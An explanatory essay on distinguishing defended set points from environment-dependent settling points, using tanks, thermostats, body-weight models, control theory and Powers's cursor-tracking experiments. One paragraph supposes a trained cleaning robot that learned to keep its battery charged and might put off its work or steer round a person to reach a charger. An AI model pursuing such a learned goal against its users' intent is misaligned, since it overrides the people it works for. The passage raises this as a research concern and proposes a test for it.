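# How to tell a defended set point from an equilibrium that depends on the environment

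## What is the difference between a defended set point and a settling point?

The temperature of a heated room, the depth of a lake, an adult's weight and the haemoglobin in someone's blood can all hold nearly steady for long stretches. This can happen in two ways. The system may act to bring the quantity back to a certain level whenever something pushes it away, and that level is a *defended set point*. Or the quantity may rest wherever an inflow and an outflow happen to balance. That level is a *settling point*, and it moves when the conditions behind the flows change. While conditions stay constant, an observer can't tell a set point from a settling point by watching the quantity alone.

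The distinction has a long history in research on body weight. Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) found no consensus framework in that field in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*. The distinction also appears in other fields under different names. For instance, *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point for hemoglobin levels or tissue oxygen delivery* (2019) contrasts a set point with a "balance point", a level that is not fixed in advance.

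### A heated room and a lake

A room has an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C. The room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, so when it is 0 °C outside, the heater has to supply 2,000 watts on average. During the night, the outside temperature drops to −10 °C. The room begins to cool, the thermostat keeps the heater on for more of each hour, and the heater soon averages 3,000 watts. The room is still close to 20 °C, but heating it now takes more electricity.

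Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a book that applies control theory to behaviour, gives the general form of such a loop. A sensor turns the quantity into a signal. A comparator subtracts that signal from a *reference signal*, a target value stored in the system or supplied to it (here, 20 °C). The difference drives an output, which acts back on the quantity to shrink the difference. The loop doesn't have to detect the cause of a disturbance, so the thermostat can work without measuring the weather or how many people are in the room giving off heat. According to Marken's equations, when the loop is working properly, the sensed value stays close to the reference and the output varies in opposition to the disturbance, as it did when 1,000 watts of extra loss brought on 1,000 watts of extra heat.

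Without the thermostat, and with the heater running at a fixed 2,000 watts, the room is again at 20 °C on the freezing day, so measuring its temperature would not reveal the change. But on the cold night, the room cools until it is losing heat at only 2,000 watts. This happens at 10 °C, where the temperature is as steady as before.

The standard example of a settling point is a lake, which *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) uses to explain one theory of body fat. Rain feeds the lake, and water leaves through an outlet, faster when the lake is deeper there. Suppose the outflow is $k$ times the depth $D$ at the outlet, and the inflow is $R$. The level stops changing when $kD = R$, at a depth of $R/k$. After one night of heavy rain, more water flows out than comes in, and the level sinks back to where it was. If the climate becomes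 permanently wetter and the inflow doubles, the depth at the outlet settles at twice its old value. The lake needs no target depth or sensor to settle, because the outflow depends on the level and the inflow doesn't.

### What pushes the quantity, and what pushes back

Both the lake after the storm and the room return to their old level after a brief disturbance. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence for distinguishing a set point from a settling point, and much depends on the kind of disturbance.

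- A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the measured quantity. It can be a brief *pulse*, such as one storm, or a door that someone opens for a minute.
- A disturbance is *sustained* if it lasts as long as the test does. A pump that draws water from the lake all summer is one, and so is a window that stays open all night. The lake sinks to a lower level and remains there while the pump runs. The room with the thermostat stays near 20 °C at a higher cost.
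- A *parameter change* is a lasting change in the conditions that govern the flows: a wetter climate, a wider outlet, thinner insulation in the walls. For an animal it might be the food supply, or the effort it takes to get at the food.

A pump and a drier climate may lower a lake by exactly the same amount, so the data don't always show whether the lake was disturbed or its underlying conditions changed. The difference depends on what the experimenter did. Pumping removes water while the underlying conditions stay the same, so the old level returns when the pump is switched off, whereas a drier climate changes the conditions themselves.

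Compensation also comes in two forms. *Passive compensation* is a return toward balance that follows from the physics of the flows. *Active compensation* is a return that the system produces by sensing the deviation and changing its output in response. Speakman and colleagues show how easily passive compensation can be mistaken for active compensation. In their example, a person weighs 70 kg, eats 12 megajoules (MJ) of food a day and burns 12. The person then starts a diet of 9 MJ a day. The body makes up the missing 3 MJ by burning fat and lean tissue, but a smaller body needs less energy, so the daily shortfall shrinks as the person loses weight. The loss stops when expenditure has fallen to 9 MJ. When the diet ends and the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, intake exceeds expenditure and weight goes up. Expenditure rises with weight until it reaches 12 MJ again, when the body has regained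 its original composition.

The example has no target weight, no signal from the fat to the brain, and no role for appetite, yet the weight curve looks like that of a body returning to a weight it defends. (Whether real dieters defend a weight has long been disputed.) The curve alone therefore can't distinguish a set point from a settling point. Telling them apart requires evidence of *compensatory effort*, a change in the system's own output that opposes the disturbance, measured separately from the quantity being held. In the room, that output is the heater's wattage. In the dieter, it would be increased eating, or a fall in energy use beyond what the lost tissue accounts for.

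*Gain* is the amount of corrective output per unit of deviation. Under *proportional control*, the correction is proportional to the present deviation, so some deviation remains during a sustained disturbance. Under *integral control*, the correction grows until it removes the deviation, if the system has the capacity. A *dead band* is a range within which no active correction occurs; a household thermostat may switch the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. *Saturation* is the point at which output can rise no further. If the heater in the example can deliver at most 4,000 watts, then at −25 °C outside it runs continuously and the room cools to 15 °C. If it gets colder outside, the room temperature falls by the same number of degrees, as it would with no thermostat, so a defended set point under too great a load looks like a settling point.

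A defended level doesn't have to be one exact number. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* (2025) treats physiological set points, such as those for blood glucose and blood pressure, as narrow ranges. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (2025), go further and warn against picturing a mammal as a room with a thermostat. When a mammal is exposed to heat or cold that challenges it, its responses work to stop the net gain or loss of heat, and its temperature stabilizes at a new level, which may be higher or lower than it would be without the challenge. So a small, sustained shift during a challenge isn't by itself evidence against active control.

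### Where the term "settling point" came from

Researchers applied the idea of a set point to body weight before that of a settling point. According to Speakman and colleagues, Kennedy proposed in 1953 that fat produces a signal that the brain senses and compares with a target. Richard Keesey and Terry Powley later expressed this idea in terms of control theory, according to an entry in the *Ingestive Classics* series of SSIB, a society for research on eating and drinking.

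"Settling point" came as a reply. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, traces it to a short paper of 1977 by Davis, who studied food intake in rats, and his student Wirtshafter. It was a thought experiment. The two asked whether a feedback system with no set point in it could account for what people then knew about weight regulation, and concluded that it could. In their model a stimulus of strength $s$, such as the taste of the food, drives eating, and body weight feeds back to weaken that drive with strength $h$. Geary supplies the equations that the paper left out. If $s$ goes up from zero and stays up, the weight gained by time $t$ is

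$$W(t) = \frac{s}{h}\left(1 - e^{-ght}\right),$$

where $g$ expresses how readily the remaining drive turns into weight. The exponential term dies away and the gain levels off at $s/h$. This is the lake's $R/k$ again. Tastier food raises the level and stronger feedback lowers it. Geary sums up the contrast in engineering terms: a set point is an input to the system, while a settling point is one of its outputs. Wirtshafter and Davis preferred their version because it was simpler, and held that only the discovery of a set point in the nervous system would justify assuming one.

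Later writers have used the term more loosely. Müller and colleagues describe a settling point as requiring no feedback control, although the original model is itself a feedback loop. Speakman and colleagues refer to passive feedback, and Geary lists their article among those that misunderstand the idea, but doesn't explain the mistake. The disagreement matters because the 1977 model doesn't fit neatly into either category. An animal that worked this way would eat more after a forced weight loss and regain the weight. By the definition given above, it defends its weight, though it holds no reference signal. Better food would raise the weight it defends. Whether a system works to restore a level is a separate question from whether it stores a target, and it seems clearest to keep "settling point" for cases like the lake, where the compensation is passive.

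### Why steadiness alone proves nothing

Even a very steady temperature isn't proof of regulation, because the environment may be just as steady. The core temperature of a large wild mammal typically varies by a little under 2 °C over a day. The body temperature of the Antarctic icefish *Chaenocephalus aceratus* varies less than that because, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, the fish spends its whole life in sea water below 0 °C whose temperature hardly changes.

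A large body can have the same effect in surroundings that do vary, because it warms and cools slowly. Seebacher, Grigg and Beard (1999), in *Crocodiles as dinosaurs*, recorded body temperatures in free-ranging crocodiles of 32 to 1,010 kg and explained them with a mathematical analysis in which the daily swing shrinks as the animals get bigger. For an imaginary 10,000 kg crocodile in the same climate, the analysis gives a winter body temperature of 31 °C that varies by less than 0.1 °C over a day, while the operative temperature (roughly, what a hollow model of the animal with no heat capacity would register) runs from 20 to 38 °C. Few mammals keep their temperature nearly that constant. The real crocodiles also regulate their temperature through behaviour, which reduces the seasonal swing. When the researchers reversed the animals' behavioural cycles in the calculation, that swing more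 than doubled.

Thermal inertia can delay a change in body temperature but, unlike active control, cannot prevent it. Loggerhead turtles' stomach temperature stayed stable when the surrounding water warmed or cooled for about 20 to 90 minutes. When the water stayed warmer or colder for more than a day, their stomach temperature followed, with a lag of about three to four hours. An experimenter who tested only the short changes could have concluded that the turtles actively regulated their temperature, though they showed no sign of doing so.

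Mitchell and colleagues infer active regulation in mammals and birds from the stability of core temperature across species of very different sizes living in very different conditions. No particular habitat or body size could explain that stability in all of them. The inference depends on this variety of circumstances, which an experimenter can create deliberately.

### Romeo and the iron filings

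In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compares how things respond to an obstacle. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and Romeo moves just as straight towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never travel round its edge, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. James writes that "with the lover it is the end which is fixed", while the path can change without limit. In his second example, air bubbles rising through water stay lodged under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position swims back down, searches, and comes out under the rim.

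James's general rule is that when conditions change, lifeless matter reaches a different apparent end, whereas an intelligent agent keeps the same end and changes its activity. Marken translates this into control theory. Romeo's distance to Juliet is the controlled quantity, "near" is its reference value, and walls and hostile relatives are disturbances that his actions offset. The translation also explains how Romeo can climb toward a meeting that hasn't happened yet, which Marken thinks James could not explain. The present gap between what Romeo perceives and a reference signal that is in him from the start causes the climbing, not the future meeting.

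James wanted a criterion for mind, and his test may be too generous for that purpose. He reports that a headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot and, after the experimenter amputates that foot, will often use the left. Other physiologists of his century took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, but James declined to say whether they were right. We don't need to answer the question of mind to tell a defended set point from a settling point. For that distinction, the test is a little too strict if taken literally, because a thermostat defends a set point but can only do so by varying the amount of heat.

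The same ambiguity arises with a *trained agent*, an AI system that learned how to choose actions through training instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose a cleaning robot finishes every training run with its battery near 80 per cent. It may have learned to keep its battery charged, in which case it will look for the charger in any building, and may put off its work or steer round a person to get there. Or the charger may just have been on the shortest route between two rooms, in which case the battery will run flat in a building with a different floor plan. Both explanations fit the training runs equally well, but they raise opposite concerns. The first is that the agent will pursue a goal in places where nobody wants it to, and the second is that a useful habit will disappear once the agent leaves the place where it was trained. Moving the charger, or blocking the way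 to it, would help distinguish the two, as the wall does in James's example of Romeo.

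## What does each predict when the environment changes?

Changing a system's surroundings is only informative if the experimenter knows beforehand how far each kind of system should move. One equation is enough to work that out:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + u + d$$

We can put numbers on the lake example with a tank that holds $x$ litres of water. A tap adds $a = 10$ litres a day, and a tenth of the water leaks out each day, so the loss rate is $b = 0.1$. A pump supplies the effort $u$, which is positive when it adds water and negative when it removes water. The disturbance $d$ is a neighbour's hose, which is off at first. With the pump and hose off, the level settles at 100 litres, where the leak equals the inflow from the tap.

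The pump can follow one of three rules:

- Under *no control*, it stays off, so $u = 0$.
- Under *proportional control*, a float senses the level and $u = k(r - x)$. The reference signal $r$ is 100 litres and the gain $k$ is 0.4, so the pump removes 0.4 litres a day for every litre above 100.
- Under *integral control*, the deviation sets how fast the pump's rate changes: $du/dt = c(r - x)$. The rate keeps falling for as long as the level is above 100, and it stays where it is once the level is back.

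Before anything happens, all three tanks contain 100 litres and all three pumps are idle.

### A push that lasts

The neighbour now leaves the hose running at 2 litres a day. Setting $dx/dt$ to zero gives the level where each tank settles. Without control, the leak must carry away 12 litres a day, so the level is $12/0.1 = 120$ litres. Under proportional control, the balance is $10 - 0.1x + 0.4(100 - x) + 2 = 0$, so the level is $52/0.5 = 104$ litres and the pump removes 1.6 litres a day. Under integral control, the pump's rate keeps changing until the level settles at exactly 100 litres, where the pump removes all 2 litres a day that the hose adds.

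A parameter change gives a similar pattern. Suppose silt partly blocks the leak and $b$ falls to 0.08. The uncontrolled tank rises to $10/0.08 = 125$ litres, and the proportional one to $50/0.48$, or about 104.2. The integral one returns to 100, where the leak now carries away only 8 litres a day and the pump removes the other 2.

| Change | No control: level, effort | Proportional: level, effort | Integral: level, effort |
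|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Hose adds 2 litres a day | 120, 0 | 104, −1.6 | 100, −2 |
| Loss rate falls to 0.08 | 125, 0 | 104.2, −1.67 | 100, −2 |

The better a system holds its level, the less we can learn from that level about what has happened to the system. In the integral tank, the only lasting effect of either change is on how the pump runs.

The level in the uncontrolled tank, like the lake's, rises in proportion to its inflow, here by 20 per cent. The level in the proportional tank moved by 4 per cent. A shift of this size may be good evidence of control if the experimenter knows that a passive system would have shifted by 20 per cent. Even without that knowledge, it is not evidence that the level is uncontrolled.

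Models of eating can behave in the same way. Speakman and colleagues describe a simulation by de Castro in which physiological factors both affect food intake and respond to it, while environmental factors only affect it. When de Castro doubled one environmental factor, the simulated body weight fluctuated, then settled 7 per cent higher, and the model held it there even though it contains no set point for weight. Someone who saw only the 7 per cent rise could conclude that the environment determines weight or that the body resists the environment, and both conclusions would be partly right.

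### The error that proportional control leaves

The 4 litres left over under proportional control are its *steady-state error*, the deviation that remains once everything has stopped changing. It can't be zero while the hose runs, because the pump only works if there is a deviation to drive it. At exactly 100 litres the pump would switch off and the level would start to rise again. In general the error is

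$$x - r = \frac{d}{b + k}$$

for a system that was resting at $r$ before the disturbance. A gain of 1.9 would cut it to 1 litre and a gain of 19.9 to a tenth of a litre, but no finite gain removes it. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, trace this result to work at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s: feedback alone makes the final error small only at the expense of high gain. High gain has problems of its own. If the float reports the level a little late, a powerful pump overshoots and then has to correct its own correction.

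Engineers first dealt with the leftover error by hand. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, they added a constant called "reset" to the controller's output and adjusted it until the error was gone. In the tank, an operator would set the pump to remove 2 litres a day on top of whatever the float called for, and the level would return to 100. Later controllers adjusted the constant automatically. They took a slow running average $z$ of their own output and added it back in, so that $u = k(r - x) + z$. If the average follows the output with a lag of $T$ days, then

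$$T\frac{dz}{dt} = u - z = k(r - x)$$

and $z$ grows for as long as any deviation remains. This is integral control, although the device contains only a lag and a loop that feeds its output back into itself. An investigator looking for a part that adds up errors might not recognise it.

Integral control takes time to remove the error. Suppose the integral pump changes its rate by $c = 0.0025$ litres a day, each day, for every litre of deviation. This is the fastest setting at which the level approaches its final value without oscillating. After the neighbour turns on the hose, the level climbs to 114.7 litres on day 20, compared with 117.3 in the tank with no control. It doesn't return to within a litre of 100 until about day 108. An experimenter who stopped at day 20 would probably conclude that neither tank was controlled.

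Most practical controllers combine proportional and integral correction. With the proportional gain of 0.4 and a lag of 6.4 days in the running average, the level peaks at 102.9 litres on day 4 and is within a tenth of a litre of 100 by day 25. The University of Illinois' *Proportional-Integral (PI) Control* explains that the proportional term dominates the early response and the integral term dominates the final one. According to the same course, zero error is guaranteed only if the loop is stable and reaches a steady state.

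### Why recovery from a brief push says little

Someone tips a single 10-litre bucket into each tank. After $t$ days, the uncontrolled tank holds $100 + 10e^{-t/10}$ litres and the proportional tank holds $100 + 10e^{-t/2}$. Their time constants are 10 days and 2 days. A time constant is the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size. After two days the tanks hold 108.2 and 103.7 litres. Both eventually return to 100 litres, as does the integral tank.

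Fast recovery is evidence of a set point only if the experimenter knows how fast the system would recover without one. A leakier tank also recovers in two days, without any pump. Speakman and colleagues report that people who have dieted or overeaten return to their old weight faster than a passive system would, and treat this as evidence of a set point. They estimate the passive rate by assuming that average intake and expenditure would otherwise have stayed the same.

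The integral tank does leave one extra clue, which is that it undershoots. Its level falls past 100 on day 20, reaches 98.6 on day 40, and then comes back up. Because the bucket was a one-off, the pump's rate must return to zero, where it started. That rate is set by a running total of deviations, which can return to zero only if deviations below 100 cancel those above it. A tank with only a leak never undershoots. An undershoot is still only a hint of regulation, not proof, because a weight on a spring also undershoots and nobody thinks a spring regulates anything.

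### Two mechanisms, one path

A lasting push seemed to separate the uncontrolled tank (120 litres) from the proportional one (104), but this worked only because both had the same tap and the same leak. Write out the equation for the proportional tank and collect the terms:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10 - 0.1x + 0.4(100 - x) + d = 50 - 0.5x + d$$

The right-hand side also describes a tank with no pump, float or reference signal, whose tap adds 50 litres a day and whose leak drains half the contents each day. If the two tanks start at the same level and receive the same disturbance, their levels stay equal, whatever the disturbance's size or timing, because $d$ enters both equations in the same way. Longer records and more precise gauges therefore don't help distinguish the tanks.

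The proof holds for any numbers. A proportional controller with inflow $a$, loss rate $b$, gain $k$ and reference $r$ has a passive twin with inflow $a + kr$ and loss rate $b + k$. Measurements of the level can determine these two sums but not the four quantities in them, so even someone who knew that a controller was present couldn't work out its reference from the level. For example, a tank with a tap of 2 litres a day, a leak of 0.1, a gain of 0.4 and a reference of 120 again has sums of 50 and 0.5, so it also rests at 100 litres. It stays 20 litres short of its reference while the pump adds 8 litres a day.

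The algebra helps explain why the argument over body weight has lasted so long. A model with a set point could have produced the same curves as Wirtshafter and Davis's model, which has none. Researchers then have to choose between the models on grounds of simplicity, when a measurement should decide.

### What tells the twins apart

Most directly, an experimenter can measure the effort, but must separate it from passive loss. With the hose running, the proportional tank's pump removes 1.6 litres a day, while its twin has no pump. Once both tanks have settled at 104 litres, total outflow has risen by 2 litres a day in each. In the controlled tank it has risen from 10 to 12, with 10.4 leaving through the leak and 1.6 through the pump. In the twin it has risen from 50 to 52, all through the leak. A meter that records only total outflow would show the same rise in both. An experimenter can see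 whether a tank has a pump, but a measurement of an animal's energy expenditure combines the two kinds of outflow.

Knowing the passive loss rate from another source solves this. If an experimenter puts a little dye into each tank at rest, the dye initially leaves the controlled tank, whose pump is idle, at a tenth per day and the twin at half per day. A loss rate of 0.1 per day would by itself give a recovery time of 10 days, so if the level recovers in 2, something else is also pushing it back. Changing the loss rate by a known fraction also works. Blocking a fifth of the leak raises the level to 104.2 litres in the controlled tank and 125 in the twin, because the leak provides only a fifth of the restoring response in the controlled tank but all of it in the twin.

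The third way is to interfere with the float. If the experimenter fixes its reading at 100 litres, the pump stays idle and the hose raises the controlled tank to 120 litres. The twin has no float, so it still rises to 104. The test also works without the hose. If the float reads 10 litres too low, the controlled tank settles at 108 litres, while the twin stays at 100.

| Intervention | Proportional tank | Passive twin |
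|---|---|---|
| Hose adds 2 litres a day | 104 | 104 |
| Blockage of a fifth of the leak | 104.2 | 125 |
| Float fixed at 100, hose adds 2 litres a day | 120 | 104 |
| Float reads 10 litres too low | 108 | 100 |

A float that fails and reads zero has a far larger effect, because the pump then adds 40 litres a day whatever the level is, and the tank fills to 500. Speakman and colleagues mention a human case that looks similar. People with a defective gene for leptin, a hormone made mainly by fat cells, eat enormously and become very obese. This supports the idea that the brain uses leptin as a signal of fatness, though most obese people have no such mutation.

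### What complete cancellation requires

Integral control returned the level to 100, which proportional control could not do at any gain. Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved a more general result for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. Suppose a controller completely removes the deviation for every disturbance of a certain class, and still does so when the properties of the thing it controls change somewhat. Then it must use feedback of the regulated quantity and contain something that can generate disturbances of that class by itself.

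Once the tank's level is back at 100, the float registers no deviation, yet the pump must keep removing 2 litres a day. If the hose delivered 3 litres, the pump would have to keep removing 3. So some part of the controller must be able to hold any constant value while receiving no error signal. An integrator can do this because its output stays constant when its input is zero.

Other disturbances need other generators. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists "integrators for steps, oscillators for sinusoids". Suppose the hose's flow varies with the seasons, by 2 litres a day either way over a year. The level then swings by about 20 litres either way in the uncontrolled tank, by about 12 in the tank with the slow integral pump, and by 4 in the tank with the proportional pump. The integral pump would cancel a constant disturbance completely, but it does worse than the proportional pump against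 a seasonal one. To cancel the swing, a controller would need an internal oscillator with a period of exactly one year. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes this need for exact calibration as the main obstacle to using the principle more widely. An integrator is the exception, because it can produce any constant without calibration, and most industrial controllers rely on one. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) found integral control in bacteria too.

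The requirement that control should survive changes in the system is essential. A pump with no float could keep the level at 100, without feedback or an integrator, by metering the neighbour's hose and removing exactly what the hose adds. But because the pump never measures the level, the level would settle at 102 if the meter read 10 per cent low, and would rise to 125 if silt blocked a fifth of the leak. An experimenter can therefore expose this kind of cancellation by changing something other than the disturbance that the system measures.

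Such a check is hard to run on a living cell, because nobody can say which parts are the controller and which are the thing controlled. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag drops this division and replaces robustness with the condition that the output must react to a sudden change in the input before it recovers. Without some such condition, adaptation would not imply an internal model, since a quantity that the disturbance never reaches stays constant without one. So a level that jumps and then comes all the way back while the disturbance continues is much better evidence of an integrator than a level that never moved.

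The theorem also concerns perfect regulation, and no measurement can show that an error is exactly zero. A pump with a gain of 19.9 and no integrator leaves an error of a tenth of a litre, which a rough gauge would miss. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, raise a related objection to the standard proofs, which assume that the controller gets no input from what it controls whenever the level is on target. A controller that only has to keep a noisy quantity within some margin violates that assumption, because it must keep reacting to the noise. Most regulation in animals probably works this way.

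### What the principle leaves out

The theorem requires a model of the disturbance. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, knowledge of the controlled system helps to keep the loop stable, but the principle doesn't require a model of that system. Baltieri and colleagues add that "model" here means a mapping that an outside analyst can draw between the states of two systems. This mapping need not correspond to any separate component that represents the world.

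The integrator doesn't have to belong to a controller either. Some machines have one in their physics. Stanford University's *Integral action* gives the example of an electric motor, whose shaft keeps turning for as long as there is a voltage, so its angle adds up the voltage over time. Complete recovery can also happen without any control system. If you pull steadily on a weight that hangs from a spring in thick oil, the weight moves, slows down and stops. Its speed returns exactly to zero while the pull continues, because the spring has stretched until it balances the pull. With suitable numbers, the speed obeys the same equation as the deviation in the integral tank. Complete recovery under a lasting push therefore rules out the leaking tank and the proportional pump, but it doesn't prove that anything is sensing and correcting, so the tests of effort and of the sensor are still necessary.

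About a stored target value, the principle says nothing. In Sontag's version, the value to which the output returns is a matter of convention, since a change of variables can always make it zero. The tank shows how a target can be absent from the machinery altogether. With $c = 0.0025$ and $r = 100$, the integral rule is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 0.0025\,(100 - x) = 0.25 - 0.0025x$$

In the second form, $u$ rises at a constant 0.25 a day and falls at a rate that depends on its level. The level settles at 100 because 0.25 divided by 0.0025 is 100, although no part of the device contains that number.

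Bin and colleagues analyse a biochemical circuit that works in this way. An input $v$ promotes the output $y$ directly, and also promotes an intermediate substance $m$ that holds the output down:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha v - \delta m, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta\frac{v}{m} - \gamma y$$

If $v$ doubles and stays doubled, $y$ rises at first. Then $m$ doubles too, and $y$ returns to its "target", $\beta\delta/\alpha\gamma$, a ratio of four rate constants that doesn't depend on $v$. The integrator is the combination $\alpha y - \beta \ln m$, which changes at the rate $\beta\delta - \alpha\gamma y$. This rate is zero only when $y$ is at its resting value. The circuit doesn't look like feedback because neither equation compares $y$ with anything.

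When a set point is a ratio of two rates, changing one of them moves the set point. If a change in the surroundings lowers the integral tank's 0.0025 to 0.002 and leaves the 0.25 unchanged, the tank defends $0.25/0.002 = 125$ litres. The uncontrolled tank settled at the same level when a fifth of its leak was blocked. The difference is again that the integral tank's pump has to add 2.5 litres a day to keep the water there.

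## How can an experimenter show that a system is working to hold something steady?

With the tanks, anyone could look at the pump and jam the float. A person or an animal has no part so easy to identify, and the experimenter often doesn't know which quantity the system holds steady, if any. William Powers, who founded a branch of psychology called perceptual control theory, devised the *test for the controlled variable* for such cases. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes it together with six experiments on people. The experimenter measures the suspected variable, the system's output, and whatever else pushes on the variable, and needs no theory of what happens inside the system.

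### The steps of the test

*DEMO1* (Powers, 1990), the manual for a teaching program, introduces control with the example of a driver in a gusty crosswind. Suppose an experimenter puts such a driver on an empty airfield next to a wind machine.

1. *Guess the variable.* Perhaps the driver is holding the car at a constant distance from a painted line.
2. *Disturb it.* The wind machine pushes the car to the left.
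3. *Predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the push.* With the steering locked, the car drifts 2 metres in five seconds.
4. *Compare the prediction with what happens.* If the car drifts 2 metres with the driver steering, the guess is wrong. If it drifts 10 centimetres, something opposed the wind.
5. *Find the output that opposed it.* The driver turned the wheel to the right as the wind rose, and straightened it as the wind fell.
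6. *Block the system's view of the variable.* With a blind over the windscreen, the car should drift again.

*To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on how to evaluate psychological therapies, explains that when a disturbance takes its full effect, the experimenter drops the guess about what the system is holding steady and tries another. The third step is easy to get wrong because the prediction has to include all the passive resistance. A loaded lorry hardly moves in a wind that would push a small car off its line, so an experimenter who based the prediction on the car would mistake the effect of the lorry's weight for skilful steering by its driver.

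The disturbance is needed because coincidence can look like control. In *Detection of Intention*, an online demonstration, three cars travel behind a red one along the same path, but only one is following it, and nobody can tell which from the undisturbed motion. When the viewer changes the red car's path with the mouse, the follower turns with it while the other two stay on the original path.

### A cursor with a hidden push

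Powers's experiments reduce the driving task to a screen and a handle. A practised subject watches a short bar of light, the cursor, which can move only up and down. Sixty times a second, a computer sets the cursor's position to the sum of the handle's position and a disturbance. The computer generates the disturbance by smoothing a series of random numbers until almost no variation faster than one cycle in five seconds remains. The subject can detect the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. Powers first used regular waves, but switched to random disturbances after a critic suggested that the subjects were memorising the pattern.

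Each run starts with the disturbance at zero while the computer records where the subject holds the cursor, which gives the reference value. The disturbance then acts for a minute. When Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle row of a grid of dots, the cursor's root mean square deviation was typically about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle's path was a mirror image of the disturbance. From a simulation that fitted the data, he estimated a loop gain of at least 30 for most subjects. Loop gain is the gain multiplied by the effect that each unit of output has on the variable. At a loop gain of 30, a slow disturbance has about a thirtieth of the effect it would have unopposed.

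The subjects could see the cursor but not the disturbance. Even so, the correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in size, while the correlation between handle and cursor was normally below 0.1. Powers concludes that a standard psychological experiment would reject the cursor as a cause of the hand movements, even though the disturbance can reach the subject only through the cursor.

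The low figure has a simple explanation. Powers's data suggested, though he didn't check this properly, that the subjects' output added up past deviations, as an integral controller's does. The cursor's deviation would then determine the handle's velocity, not its position. A handle that wanders up and down within fixed limits passes each position about as often on the way up as on the way down, so over a long run its position doesn't correlate with its velocity. An experimenter who compared the cursor with the handle's velocity might well find the missing correlation.

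Powers describes typical runs without saying how many people took part, so the article is closer to a set of classroom demonstrations than to a survey of human ability. But the demonstrations are easy to repeat. The *DEMO1* manual tells teachers to expect a correlation of about −0.95 between handle and disturbance and 0.2 or less between handle and cursor, with both improving with practice.

In a second experiment, the subjects chose where to hold the cursor, and the results were the same around the new position. So neither the dots nor the apparatus set the reference value. In a third experiment, Powers asked for any slow rhythmic movement of the cursor. Before the disturbance began, the hand moved in the same rhythm as the cursor. Once it began, the cursor kept its rhythm while the hand movements became irregular. He judged this result by eye. A system can therefore hold a pattern of movement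 steady, and someone who watched only the hand would have seen the regularity disappear.

### Four cursors and one handle

In the fifth experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by equal amounts, cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and cursors 2 and 4 in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick one cursor and hold it steady. The chosen cursor stayed where it was, and the other three wandered.

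All four cursors are visible to the subject and the hand affects them all, so an experimenter can't use either fact to tell which one the subject is controlling. Correlation with the handle is misleading, because the cursor most strongly correlated with it would be one the subject isn't controlling. If the subject holds cursor 1 almost perfectly, and the four disturbances are unrelated but equally strong, the handle's correlation with each of the other cursors is about 0.7 in magnitude. Powers reports values from 0 to 0.8 for variables that the subject wasn't controlling.

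He used a *stability factor* instead. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection that reprints the article, gives it as

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{exp}}}{V_{\text{obs}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{obs}}$ is the variance that the variable actually shows and $V_{\text{exp}}$ is the variance to expect if nobody were controlling it. To get the expected variance, the experimenter works out how much the handle alone and the disturbance alone would make the variable vary, and adds the two variances. This is how much the variable would vary if the handle and the disturbance had nothing to do with each other.

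Suppose the handle and the disturbance of cursor 1 each have a standard deviation of 10 units. Each variance is 100, so the expected variance is 200. If the correlation between them is −0.99, the observed variance is $100 + 100 - 2(0.99)(10)(10) = 2$. The ratio of expected to observed variance is 100, its square root is 10, and $S = -9$. For cursor 2, whose disturbance is unrelated to the handle's movements, the observed variance is also 200 and $S = 0$.

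Powers gives −4 to −9 as typical for a cursor that the subject is holding. For the others he gives anything between +1 and −1 on short runs, and values close to 0 on runs of ten minutes. (The +1 must be a loose figure. The variance of a sum of two terms is at most twice the sum of their variances, so the score of a single cursor can't exceed about 0.29.)

The stability factor reflects how much of the disturbance the subject cancels, which the correlation does not measure. A subject who moved the handle in perfect opposition to the disturbance, but only half as far as necessary, would have a correlation of −1 and a stability factor of only −1.2.

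*Nature of Control*, another online demonstration, defines the expected variation differently, as the variation that would have occurred if the person had done nothing. Cursor 1 then has an expected variance of 100, and the same formula gives −6. Cursor 2 scores +0.29, as if the subject were destabilising it. In a sense the subject is, because the hand movements that control cursor 1 also shake cursor 2, but the score isn't evidence that the subject is doing anything about cursor 2. Powers's method avoids this misleading result. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

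The experimenter then covers the cursors with strips of card. When Powers covered the chosen cursor, the person lost control of it, but covering any or all of the other three had no effect. The second result is also necessary because it shows that the card itself doesn't disrupt control. Covering the person's eyes instead would disrupt nearly everything the person does, so a loss of control could be due to confusion or distress.

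In the last experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than a cursor's position. Most were baffled at first. Eventually they saw that they could, for example, keep cursor 1 level with cursor 4 while both drifted up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line. Powers counts 16 fixed aspects that a subject could control, though only one at a time, because the handle moves in only one dimension.

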